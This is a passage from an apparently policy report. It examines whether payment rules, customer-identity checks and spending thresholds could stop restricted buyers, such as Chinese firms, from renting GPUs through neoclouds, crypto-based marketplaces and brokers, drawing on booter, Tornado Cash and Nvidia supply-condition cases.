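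Booters adapted to make detection harder. Some sent customers to PayPal through an intermediate website that hid where they had come from. Others made customers open a support ticket before they could pay, which defeated automatic monitoring but also drove away people who wanted to buy immediately.

*Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, later used a leaked database to study vDOS, a large booter that earned more than $597,000 over two years. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), reporting the findings, said that vDOS took more than $42,000 a month in PayPal and Bitcoin payments at its peak in mid-2015, and that the intervention halved its profits and helped to reduce attacks by at least 40 per cent. vDOS had dropped regulated payment processors in favour of Bitcoin. *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, used the same records to follow its customers and found that those who had paid by regulated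 methods were unlikely to switch.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, report that interventions pushed booters from cards to cryptocurrency. According to an FBI affidavit cited in Intel 471's *Will recent police action deter DDoS-for-hire services*, customers now usually pay in cryptocurrency, though some booters still take PayPal. In December 2022, police seized the domains of 48 of the largest booters, half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues found that worldwide attacks then fell by 20 to 40 per cent, for at most about six weeks. Over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. Because police seized domains rather than blocking payments, this result does not test a payment rule, but it does show that the booter market was still busy eight years after PayPal began closing accounts.

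The two findings are compatible. Many of the customers who could no longer use PayPal in 2014 and 2015 probably gave up, while later customers arrived when cryptocurrency was normal in the market and easier to buy. A study that ended in 2016 could measure only the losses. This suggests that a card rule for GPU rental would have its largest effect early and among casual customers.

### A lawful seller and a hidden buyer

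In all these cases the seller was breaking the law or the payment company's terms, and anyone could find the seller by placing an order. By contrast, a GPU host is usually a lawful business, and the concern is one of its customers. If an investigator buys GPU time with a test card, the transaction reveals the host's acquirer, which is not secret, but none of the host's other customers. A card network can therefore make hosts check their customers, but it cannot itself find the evader.

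Test purchases would still be useful for checking compliance. A tester could spend more than the network's threshold under a name without supporting documents and see whether the machines kept running. This part of the earlier campaigns transfers best to GPU rental because it tests something the host controls. Each test would cost more than buying counterfeit pills did, by an amount that depends on the threshold. The tests would catch hosts that skip the identity check but miss those that accept a good forgery or a front company.

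GPU rental also lacks the bottleneck that made the spam campaign promising. Few acquirers would knowingly serve an illegal pharmacy, so a seller that lost its bank had few alternatives, whereas almost any acquirer will serve a GPU host. The card network's power over the host would come instead from the threat of using the MATCH list to exclude it from card payments altogether. That threat is strong for a neocloud that depends on small customers who sign up online, but much weaker for one that relies on a few large contracts paid by bank transfer.

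Mistakes would also do more harm. When a network wrongly cut off an account that sold counterfeit software, few people outside the trade suffered. A GPU host that loses its acquirer may have to stop serving hundreds of researchers and small firms in the middle of their work, and its owners could spend five years on a list that other acquirers consult. A fair rule would need an appeal to someone other than the acquirer that made the decision.

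Someone would also have to file the complaints. In the software campaign, only a brand's owner could complain that a site was selling counterfeits of it. McCoy and colleagues found two sellers that kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products while still selling counterfeits of other brands. Nobody has a similar interest in whether a GPU host checks passports, except perhaps competitors that pay to check them. The Commerce Department could refer cases, but the card network would then be acting on a government's suspicion about a business that had broken no law.

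Identity checks may also drive away customers. When one of the pharmacies began asking new customers for photo identification to keep out test buyers, an advertiser complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders were being completed. People who buy prescription drugs from spam have unusual reasons to stay anonymous, so the figure does not apply to GPU customers. But a host that fears a similar loss of orders will be tempted to have its payments coded as web hosting.

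### Disputes over private regulation

A GPU rule would also become part of an existing argument about whether payment companies should regulate lawful businesses at all. The dispute over gun shops began with a separate category code for gun and ammunition shops, which the International Organization for Standardization approved in September 2022 at the request of Amalgamated Bank of New York. Supporters hoped the code would help banks notice unusual buying before a mass shooting, while opponents feared it would lead to a list of gun owners. The code shows a bank that a customer spent $900 at a gun shop, but not whether they bought a rifle or a safe, and a code for GPU rental would have the same limitation.

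Visa and Mastercard said they would adopt the merchant category code for gun shops, then paused in March 2023 as Republican-led states moved to ban it. California passed a law that year requiring networks to make the code available by July 2024 and acquirers to assign it to gun shops by May 2025. Colorado and New York passed similar laws in 2024. By mid-2024, 17 other states had prohibited the code or limited its use. The networks prepared to offer it where the law required it. At the end of 2025, no federal statute had settled the conflict. GPU hosts have no constituency comparable to gun owners, but a state that wanted to attract data centres could pass a similar ban on a code for GPU rental.

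The restrictions on adult games at Steam and itch.io show how a vague card network rule can become stricter by the time it reaches a merchant. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop processing payments for platforms that sold games depicting rape and incest. In July 2025, Valve, which runs Steam, banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors or their card networks and banks, and removed many adult games. Itch.io, a smaller store used by independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them.

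Mastercard replied on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game platforms, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve said that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that are illegal or may damage the network's brand. Both accounts can be true, because an acquirer that faces a fine under an open-ended rule has an incentive to read it broadly, and the merchant has no contract with the network and so cannot argue with it. Valve kept its new rule. Itch.io began listing free adult games again at the end of July, but was still looking for processors willing to handle paid ones.

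An acquirer might treat GPU hosts the same way. If the card network's rule required only that hosts prevent misuse by sanctioned or restricted parties, a cautious acquirer could drop every small host with many foreign customers. A rule requiring identity checks above a stated sum would give the acquirer less discretion to do so.

President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, targeted banks and other financial companies that refuse customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business activities. It directed banking regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for past cases of what it called politicised or unlawful debanking. In October 2025, two of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed to bar themselves from penalising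 banks over reputation risk. In December, the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had inappropriately restricted lawful industries, including firearms, energy and digital assets.

The order instructs federal agencies and does not change Visa's or Mastercard's rules. In practice, it would mainly affect acquirers that are banks, because their regulators might ask why they had dropped a lawful GPU host. An acquirer could defend dropping a host that failed to verify its customers, since that decision would rest on a measurable risk rather than disapproval of the business. A policy of refusing any host that accepts cryptocurrency would be much harder to defend under an administration that counts digital-asset firms among the victims of debanking.

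Congress could take the decision away from the networks, as it did with online gambling in 2006, by defining which GPU rentals are unlawful and requiring payment companies to block them. A bank can usually use a gambling site's merchant category code to decide whether to block a payment, but a GPU host's code would not be enough because the same host may serve both a university and a front company. A statute would therefore still have to require hosts to check their customers.

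## How decentralised marketplaces and crypto-native providers would respond

Someone has to carry out any rule about payments or customer checks. On most platforms that advertise decentralised GPUs, an ordinary company or foundation handles customer sign-up. The platforms' likely responses depend less on whether they use a token than on who runs the sign-up page, who owns the chips and whether those owners need to buy more chips.

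### Whom a government could order to check customers

| Type of provider | Who holds the money | Who holds the chips | Who could receive an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that accepts cryptocurrency through a payment processor | The processor briefly, then the company | The company | The company |
| Company that runs a marketplace of other people's GPUs | The company, until it pays the owners | Independent owners | The company and each owner |
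| Token protocol with separate front ends (the websites and programs that customers use to reach it) | A smart contract, or whoever runs the front end | Independent owners | Whoever runs a front end, and each owner |
| Broker who matches parties by smart contract | The smart contract, until it releases payment | The broker or its clients | The broker, the owner and the data centre that houses the machines |

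A company that rents out its own machines is the easiest to regulate. DigitalOcean, for example, accepts stablecoins from more than 400 kinds of wallet, as well as cards and bank debits. Such a company would probably comply if a government told it to stop accepting stablecoins or to verify the customers who use them, because it would lose at most one of several payment options.

Companies that run marketplaces are nearly as easy to find. Beta360, registered in Singapore, operates the marketplace of Spheron AI (2025). CUDO Compute, a British company, lists its sellers' hardware and reserves the right to require verification for access. SF Compute requires customers to pay in advance or by credit card. The marketplace usually knows more about the renter than the owner of the chips does, so an order to the marketplace would be more useful than one to each owner.

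Some platforms with their own tokens also belong in this group. The *Privacy Policy* of io.net calls it a decentralised infrastructure site but names a company, io.net, inc. Customers rent GPUs with credits bought by card or with the stablecoin USDC or io.net's token. The company's page *What payment methods does io.net accept*, last updated in April 2026, says 95 per cent of users pay mainly in dollars or USDC. If that unaudited figure is right, few customers need the token.

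As of October 2026, a separate io.net page, *Overview*, lists a 5 per cent fee on card payments and no fee on USDC or the token. The start-up with eight H100s would pay an extra $168 to pay its $3,360 bill by card. A rule that pushed customers towards cards would therefore run counter to io.net's pricing, which makes crypto the cheaper way to pay.

The Render Network, which began by renting out GPUs for graphics, has a computing service called Dispersed. Its customers pay by credit card, debit card, gift code or a similar method (Dispersed, 2026), while the GPU owners receive their earnings in the network's token. The Cayman Islands foundation that represents the network in its contracts requires every user's legal name, email address, nationality and home address, and may ask for identity or company documents. A ban on cryptocurrency payments by customers would hardly affect this service.

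Dispersed's (2026) terms for GPU owners show why an order to the owner may achieve little. Owners need the foundation's approval to join, but they must acknowledge that nobody guarantees the customers have been vetted. They are responsible for monitoring what customers do on their machines, yet they are not allowed to keep any data related to customers' jobs. An owner who obeyed these terms might have very little to give an investigator.

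Aethir sells computing time for its own token, ATH. According to Aethir's *Get Started*, a customer fills in an application form, acquires ATH and then rents a server. The shortest rental is a week, and Aethir takes renewal payments from the customer's wallet. Aethir's *Complete KYC Verfication* describes an identity check, including a live image of the person's face, for everyone who claims or withdraws tokens earned through its products. The stated purpose of the check is to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. A rule on GPU rental would also have to cover people who spend tokens, and the application form is an obvious place to add a check.

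Akash is closer to a true protocol. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, describes it as an open-source marketplace where users lease computing power from independent data-centre operators. Akash Network's *Privacy Policy* names the Decentralized Cloud Foundation as the website's operator. Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) for a related service, Homenode, are a contract with the company Overclock Labs. A government could send orders to both organisations, but a customer who reached the protocol through other software would not have to deal with either.

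### Three hundred servers in Brisbane

The best-documented case of GPU rental for cryptocurrency involved a broker named Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner. He persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers containing Nvidia H100s. In June 2024 his company installed more than 300 of the servers in a data centre in Brisbane, Australia. Three weeks later the servers were processing AI algorithms for a company in Beijing. Raffaele Huang of The Wall Street Journal reported the case in August 2024, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game*.

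On the platforms that Aw and others used, buyers and sellers agreed terms in a smart contract, a program on a public ledger that can carry out an agreement automatically. The contract identified each party only by a string of letters and numbers, and the buyer paid in cryptocurrency. Aw said even he might not know who the buyer was. He and others said Chinese AI companies often made such deals through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere. Lawyers told the Journal that this was all legal at the time.

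With eight chips per server, 300 servers hold 2,400 H100s. Their total processing performance is about 38 million (2,400 × 15,832), more than three times the 12,000,000 threshold of the 2026 remote-access rule. The actual price is unknown, but at the assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the customer would have paid $144,000 a day, or about $4.3 million for 30 days.

Most of the payment controls would have had little effect on this deal. No one paid by card, so a limit on prepaid cards or a new merchant category code would not have applied. A rule that accepted cryptocurrency only from hosted wallets could have led an investigator to an exchange, but Aw's company would have had to apply the rule to its own customer. A same-name check on a bank transfer from a Singapore subsidiary would not have revealed any connection to Beijing.

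The 2026 rule would affect the deal because the data centre could find it harder to obtain more chips if its customer is unidentified or has a parent company in Beijing. This would matter to a broker who wants to expand. Zuhair reported in *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips* that Aw was raising money to add servers with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

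The contract may have hidden less than it seemed to, since someone involved evidently knew the customer was in Beijing and the Journal was able to report it. A customer renting 2,400 GPUs also needs technical support and a way to report failed machines, which usually means talking to a person. The case is good evidence that brokers have supplied large clusters in exchange for cryptocurrency, but it is a single case, and part of the account comes from a man who was selling the service.

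### Verify, block, move, split or resell

Platforms could respond in several ways, and most have already done something similar for other reasons. The easiest is to verify only large customers. io.net manually reviews first deposits of $1,000 or more, according to *What payment methods does io.net accept*. It requires customers who want monthly invoices to be registered companies, pass a credit check and sign a contract. According to *Overview*, a notice in the platform's documentation, customers would have to go through the sales team to rent a whole physical server from October 2025. These measures probably exist to limit fraud and bad debts, but they show that a platform with a token can treat large customers much as an ordinary cloud does.

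Blocking customers by country is also cheap. io.net already refuses cards from North Korea, Iran, Syria, Cuba and Russia. Aethir excludes people from a similar list of sanctioned countries and regions, and applies the same test to a company's officers and shareholders. Neither list includes China, because both are based on sanctions rather than export controls. Adding China would be simple, but it would turn away many customers whom the 2026 rule does not cover, such as a Chinese student paying for a few hours. It would also miss Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

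Moving to another country would protect a platform less than it might expect. US export controls on chips apply wherever the chips go, so a marketplace that moved from Delaware to the Cayman Islands would still depend on owners who need American hardware. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, claimed for years to have no headquarters, but in November 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included anti-money-laundering failures and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. A platform worried only about the 2026 rule might do better to move its machines to the United States, because the rule does not apply to machines there.

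A platform could also separate its front end from its protocol, so that the company verifies customers on its own website while other people run websites that don't. ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, did something close to this in 2021. It stopped asking customers for identity documents after it began routing their trades through decentralised exchanges, then announced plans to dissolve the company. The creators of bZx, a trading protocol, transferred control to its token holders, partly hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the token holders' organisation, Ooki DAO, and won in 2023. But the organisation never appeared in court, so the judgment is a weak test of the legal argument.

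Resale needs no legal restructuring and is already common. When reviewers from the research firm SemiAnalysis rented two machines from a marketplace that presented itself as decentralised, they found one in Montreal, in a data centre run by NexGen Cloud, and the other in Melbourne, in one run by Sharon AI. Both are ordinary cloud companies. Dispersed also expects some customers to arrive through service providers that connect to its network, although its user terms forbid customers to let third parties use it. As with other resale arrangements, the compute provider may never learn who the final customer is. If regulators tightened the rules for one type of platform, most of the affected customers would probably reach another through resale.

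A company with a bank account, a brand and a need for new chips would probably lose less by checking large customers than by trying to evade the restrictions. Brokers and smaller protocols have less to lose from evasion. This is an inference from how the platforms work now, since no government has yet imposed such a rule on any of them.

### What the Tornado Cash cases settled

The litigation over Tornado Cash, a mixing service on Ethereum, is the best guide to what a government can do about software that nobody operates. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, sanctioned the service in August 2022 and listed the addresses of its smart contracts. The developers had given up the power to change the main contracts in 2020. Users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024) a federal appeals court ruled for them, holding that the unchangeable contracts were not property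 that the sanctions law allowed OFAC to block, because nobody owned them or could stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

A Dutch court convicted one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors pointed to the developers' control of the website that most customers used. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

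Sanctions also reduced use of the mixer, even though its contracts kept running. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported in 2024 that activity fell immediately and stayed lower. Many people were evidently unwilling to use the mixer without a convenient website, or to risk dealing with a sanctioned service.

These cases suggest that a government could probably order whoever runs a GPU marketplace's website to check customers, but might be unable to impose any requirements on the protocol itself. The protection for software is limited, because *Van Loon* concerned contracts that nobody could alter, whereas holders of Render's token vote on changes to how the network pays GPU owners. The ruling also interpreted a sanctions statute, so it does not decide what Congress or the Commerce Department could require of people who rent out chips.

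GPU rental also gives regulators someone to act against, because somebody has to keep the machines powered and connected, whereas a mixer can operate entirely on the ledger. A government can order that person to stop serving unidentified customers, even if nobody controls the protocol. Finding and supervising thousands of owners in dozens of countries would be slow, so this approach would work better for a few large sites than for gaming computers in people's homes.

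Some platforms may argue that cryptocurrency law exempts them. In *U.S. Digital Asset Regulation Ushers in a New Era for AI Infrastructure* (2025), Aethir welcomed a bill under which node operators would not count as money transmitters. Even if that exemption became law, it would cover only money transmission, so platforms would need a separate exemption from a rule about who may rent GPUs.

### Advertised, available and networked chips

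The danger from these marketplaces depends on how many useful chips they can supply, and the totals they publish are poor evidence of that. In 2024, Aethir's *Achieve unprecedented AI scalability* advertised "thousands of H100s". The company has since claimed more than 400,000 "GPU containers", but a container can be part of a machine, so this figure is not comparable to a count of chips.

Platforms that pay owners for keeping machines available give them a reason to register machines that nobody rents or that do not exist. io.net tightened its checks in April 2024 after people connected large numbers of fake GPUs to its network. Cointelegraph reported that the number of active connections then fell from about 600,000 to 10,000. According to its documentation, *Overview*, io.net now tests each device before paying a reward. It also stopped rewarding one family of processors after reports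 that people were trying to abuse the scheme with them.

Customers may not be able to rent the GPUs a platform lists. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent GPUs from Akash, which advertised 64 active providers, for their review *Akash Network*. They could not get an H100 or an H200, and they gave up on renting a single gaming card, an RTX 4090, after waiting several hours. In *Aethir*, the same reviewers thought that the decentralised model suited cloud gaming but had not yet taken off for AI. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* places both Akash and Aethir in its "underperforming" tier. Two company-run marketplaces, Vast.ai and CUDO Compute, rank one tier higher, the lowest that the firm recommends. The tests were brief, and supply may have improved since.

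Revenue gives another rough measure. In February 2025, Aethir (2025) claimed $36 million in annual recurring revenue. If all of it came from renting out H100s at $2.50 an hour, that would be 14.4 million GPU-hours a year, or about 1,640 chips running continuously. The number of chips would be higher if Aethir charged less and lower if some of the revenue came from gaming or other services. The company may also have grown considerably since then.

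There appears to be no independent count of the whole market. The Brisbane cluster, the revenue figure and the test rentals are consistent with an order-of-magnitude guess of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs across these platforms. This guess should also exclude some double counting, because the same machine can appear on several marketplaces and on its owner's website.

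Decentralised marketplaces could hardly supply GPUs on the scale that large Chinese companies rent them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in South-East Asia, and that the AI developer Moonshot has discussed clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs in Europe. A decentralised marketplace could still be large enough for a smaller company that wants to adapt an existing model, or for a criminal who needs a few dozen chips.

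Only some of the available chips can work closely together. The GPUs in a modern training cluster exchange data over connections far faster than an ordinary internet link, so a thousand chips in one building are much more useful for training than a thousand in different cities. Serving an existing model to users, known as inference, needs less coordination because separate machines can answer separate requests. Moonshot wanted its European clusters for inference. A market of scattered machines could therefore help a restricted company run a model, even if those machines were no use for training a large one.

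### Training over scattered machines

Researchers have made slow connections less of an obstacle. In ordinary training, every chip shares its updates to the model after each step, and a step may take only a few seconds. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send at one gigabit per second. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *DiLoCo* (2023) that each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes and start again from the result. The sites then exchange data hundreds of times less often.

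The US company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in late 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. Its next model, INTELLECT-2, followed in May 2025 and had 32 billion parameters. The company built it by improving an existing model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the results. Volunteers' machines, which could work separately, generated the attempts, and a smaller group of machines updated the model.

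The most relevant result for decentralised marketplaces is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that a team working on a cryptocurrency network described in March 2026. The team trained it from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and anyone with suitable hardware could join. About 20 participants contributed at a time, each with roughly eight B200 GPUs. The team reported that the model performed comparably to older models that other companies had trained in a single data centre with similar amounts of computation.

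This run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by a standard approximation (6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens). The research institute Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, is more than 40 times as high. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in internet-based training runs had been growing about twentyfold a year but was still around a thousand times smaller than in the largest conventional runs. Growth at that rate would matter if it continued, though it started from a very small base. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on a conventional cluster of 512 H200s.

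Developers who train across scattered sites still need expensive hardware. The Covenant participants used data-centre chips, which are harder to obtain than gaming cards, and about 160 B200s are just under half the threshold of the 2026 rule. The more immediate concern is that a customer could rent a modest cluster from each of several ordinary providers and combine them in one training run. Each provider would see a customer too small to investigate.

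The method might also make the sites subject to the rule, which counts linked data centres together. Several sites training one model for the same Chinese company would seem to be linked. BIS has apparently not said whether a customer can link sites without their operators' knowledge, and an operator could hardly report a link it did not know about.

### Chip sellers, landlords and ordinary money

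A GPU owner who can ignore a payment rule may still need new chips, and Nvidia has begun attaching conditions to their sale. The Financial Times reported on 3 November 2026 that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) states that the newspaper had five sources. Nvidia's staff gave the instruction verbally, and it applied to new contracts worldwide but not to existing leases. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

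Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half. Providers in South-East Asia that want to join Nvidia's partner programme must accept its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence. One group in Singapore told the Financial Times that finding enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States was difficult.

The conditions became stricter after the US government announced the remote-access rule on 16 November. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* cites a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips had warned neoclouds not to rent any capacity to Chinese firms if they wanted to keep buying. That warning goes well beyond the rule, which has a threshold and allows licences. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* notes that CNBC's report relied on two anonymous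 sources and neither Nvidia nor BIS immediately commented.

Supply may already have tightened. Leon, in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, relays a Financial Times report that Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship for now. Leon also writes that B300 rental prices fell by about 7 per cent in a month as Asian providers looked for American customers. These changes could make customer checks stricter or looser. Outlook India points out that neoclouds depend on keeping costly machines in constant use, so a host with empty servers has more reason to accept a customer it cannot identify.

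These conditions concern customers' nationality rather than how they pay, but a host that knows its customers only by wallet address cannot show that 51 per cent of its business is non-Chinese, let alone all of it. Chip sellers could therefore push providers towards identity checks without mentioning cryptocurrency. Some decentralised platforms would also face this pressure. Aethir, for example, obtains capacity from members of Nvidia's partner programme.

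Chip sellers have little power over an owner who already has enough chips, or who buys gaming cards from a shop. Sellers can also easily drop an unwritten condition when sales slow, and providers have nobody to appeal to if a seller applies one unfairly. The evidence for these conditions comes from anonymous sources, so it is too early to say how consistently sellers enforce them.

The companies that house the machines also have leverage. Nvidia rates its eight-H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 300 comparable machines would draw about 3 megawatts before cooling, which is too much to hide in an office. A data-centre company knows which tenant is using the power and can disconnect that tenant, but it does not know who rents the tenant's machines. It would have to require customer checks in the lease and inspect the tenant's records, as an acquirer might inspect a GPU host's.

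Most owners also need ordinary money to pay for electricity, rent and loans. Customers of Aethir can have a trading firm, Auros, convert their payments into Aethir's token, and owners have to sell tokens to cover their bills. According to *Overview*, io.net does not pay rewards directly into accounts at exchanges, so owners who want dollars must receive tokens in a self-hosted wallet and then usually move them to an exchange. The exchange will normally verify the owner's identity, so a government can use its records to get the name and address of somebody who controls the machines, but not to learn about the customer who used the GPUs.

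## Where to set the spending threshold, and what it costs lawful customers

Most of the controls described so far would probably apply only to customers who spend more than a set amount. If that threshold is high, a customer can rent hundreds of GPUs without giving a verified name, but lowering it makes more students and hobbyists prove who they are. No government appears to have proposed a spending threshold for GPU rental, so the amounts compared here are illustrative.

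### What the money rents

A rental costs the number of GPUs × hours × hourly price. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed so far, the 758 H100s that together pass the 12,000,000 TPP threshold of the 2026 remote-access rule cost $45,480 a day (758 × 24 × 2.50) and about $1.36 million over 30 days. A $500 prepaid card buys 200 GPU-hours, or eight H100s for 25 hours.

Posted prices are now well above $2.50 an hour. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median hourly prices for November 2026 of $3.92 for an H100 and $9.32 for a B300, without a long-term commitment. At $3.92, the 758 H100s cost $71,313 a day and $2.14 million over 30 days. The prepaid card buys about 128 GPU-hours, and the $500,000 a month that one crypto-card brand advertised covers 177 H100s instead of 277. The older figure of $2.50 is closer to the price of a long contract earlier in the year. *The Great GPU Shortage*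 (SemiAnalysis, 2026) put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026.

Prices for the same chip also vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s priced from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists an H100 at $4.50 an hour, or from $0.79 if Nebius can take the machine back at any time. A customer with $50,000 could therefore buy about 4,100 GPU-hours at the most expensive provider, or up to 63,000 if the lowest interruptible price held.

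Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Renting the 223 B300s that pass the remote-access threshold costs about $1.50 million for 30 days at Sarı's median price, 30 per cent less than renting H100s with the same total TPP. At the median price for reserved B300s, $5.02 an hour, the cost falls to about $806,000.

A fixed dollar threshold would also catch different customers as prices change. Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). A customer who used 12,000 GPU-hours a month would have paid $46,200 in September and $54,000 in October, crossing a $50,000 threshold without renting any more. Price trackers also show rents rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn data showing a 35 per cent rise in H100 rents since January, and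 World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) cites Silicon Data for a rise from just under $2 to nearly $3 by August.

Egan and Heim would avoid these problems by setting the threshold in total computing operations. A card issuer could not apply such a threshold because it sees only the amount charged. If payment companies are to enforce the rule, the threshold has to be set in dollars, and somebody has to keep adjusting it.

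### Three thresholds compared

The table gives the cost of four rentals. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task. The GPU-hours are illustrative, since projects of each kind vary widely in size.

| Rental | GPU-hours | H100 at $2.50 | H100 at $3.92 | B300 at $9.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs for a day | 192 | $480 | $753 | $1,789 |
| A fine-tuning project by the start-up: eight GPUs for a week | 1,344 | $3,360 | $5,268 | $12,526 |
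| Alder Robotics' order: 64 GPUs for 30 days | 46,080 | $115,200 | $180,634 | $429,466 |
| A large training run: 10,000 GPUs for 90 days | 21.6 million | $54 million | $84.7 million | $201 million |

Suppose a provider must verify every customer who spends more than $1,000 in 30 days. An unverified customer could still rent an eight-H100 server for a day at $3.92 per GPU-hour. A student could run an RTX 4090, a gaming card, all month for about $346 at Sarı's median price. The start-up would have to identify itself, and so would almost any company doing serious work on data-centre GPUs.

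A $50,000 threshold would exempt the start-up and many university projects. It would apply to Alder, but an unverified customer could still run nearly 18 H100s continuously, enough to adapt a model or serve one to a modest number of users.

If the spending threshold were $1 million, Alder would also avoid the check. An unverified customer could run about 354 H100s, which provide 47 per cent of the computing power at which the 2026 rule applies, or 149 B300s, which provide 67 per cent. The large training run would still cross the spending threshold within about a day.

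Egan and Heim would start far higher, at roughly the computation used to train GPT-4, which by the estimate they cite cost $50 million. Providers would warn customers at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without a completed check. Egan and Heim expect nearly all customers to use either far less computation than the threshold or at least that much, so few lawful customers would be near it. That expectation is reasonable for a threshold in the tens of millions of dollars, but much less so for one of $50,000, which an ordinary company could cross in a busy month.

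Egan and Heim accept that their threshold would miss smaller models, including some that raise concerns about biochemical weapons. They argue that lowering it enough to catch every such model would burden the industry heavily and produce too much information to be useful. The hackers' servers that prompted the 2021 executive order need even less computing power. A spending threshold can therefore help detect large training runs, but it is a poor way to find people who do damage with a few machines.

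### Splitting across accounts and providers

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their deposits to stay under the limit, which is called structuring. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rule for more than a decade. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks reported far more transactions and customers became more evasive. Structuring is a crime, but splitting a GPU order to stay under a spending threshold would not be one unless Congress made it so.

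A threshold on individual payments is the easiest to evade, since the start-up could divide its bill among several cards or pay by the hour. A running total for each customer is much stronger, and it should cover any 30-day period. If the total restarted each calendar month, a customer could spend $49,000 on 31 January and another $49,000 the next day. Even with a running total, a customer could spend $49,000 a month for a year, which buys 150,000 H100-hours.

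Alder could stay below a $50,000 threshold by splitting its order across four accounts, each billed about $45,000. If all four are at one provider, the provider can look for shared cards, wallets, devices and contact details. It may also notice the machines exchanging large amounts of data, which training one model would require. Machines that each serve a finished model to different users would not exchange data this way. Egan and Heim think providers probably already look for some of these links between accounts, to stop customers from evading their terms of service.

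If Alder uses four providers instead, each sees an unremarkable customer. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. They ask the government for guidance, and point out that US antitrust authorities have accepted well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

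This method works only if providers have a reliable identifier to match. Alder could give each provider a different email address and card, and nobody would have verified its name because it stays below the threshold. The providers would need a company number or similar identifier from every customer, which brings back part of the burden the threshold was meant to remove. Egan and Heim do suggest a tiered system, with light checks for all customers and thorough ones above the threshold.

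The 2026 rule is harder to evade by splitting, because it adds up what all covered companies receive at a data centre and any linked sites. But if a spending threshold let small customers stay unidentified, the data centre could not calculate a reliable total.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a group of providers has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are evaders, and uses a payment check that flags 60 per cent of evaders and 2 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody appears to have published real ones for GPU rental. The check would flag 60 evaders (100 × 0.60) and 1,998 lawful customers (99,900 × 0.02). About 3 per cent of the flagged customers would be evaders, and the other 40 evaders would pass.

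This result arises because evaders are rare. If providers refused every customer the check flagged, they would turn away 33 lawful customers for each evader. Such a flag can justify asking a customer a question, but it is far too weak to justify closing an account in the middle of a training run.

Checking a second signal can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose the providers apply another test with the same accuracy to only the flagged customers. It would flag 36 of the 60 evaders and about 40 of the 1,998 lawful customers, so 47 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. But the providers would miss 64 evaders instead of 40.

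This calculation assumes that the two signals are independent, which may not be true in practice. A researcher in a country with few credit cards might pay with a prepaid card and also connect through a VPN, both for innocent reasons. If the second test picked out 20 per cent of the wrongly flagged customers instead of 2 per cent, about 400 of them would still be flagged, and only 8 per cent of the flags would be right. A payment signal is therefore most useful alongside a different kind of evidence, such as a company registration that doesn't exist.

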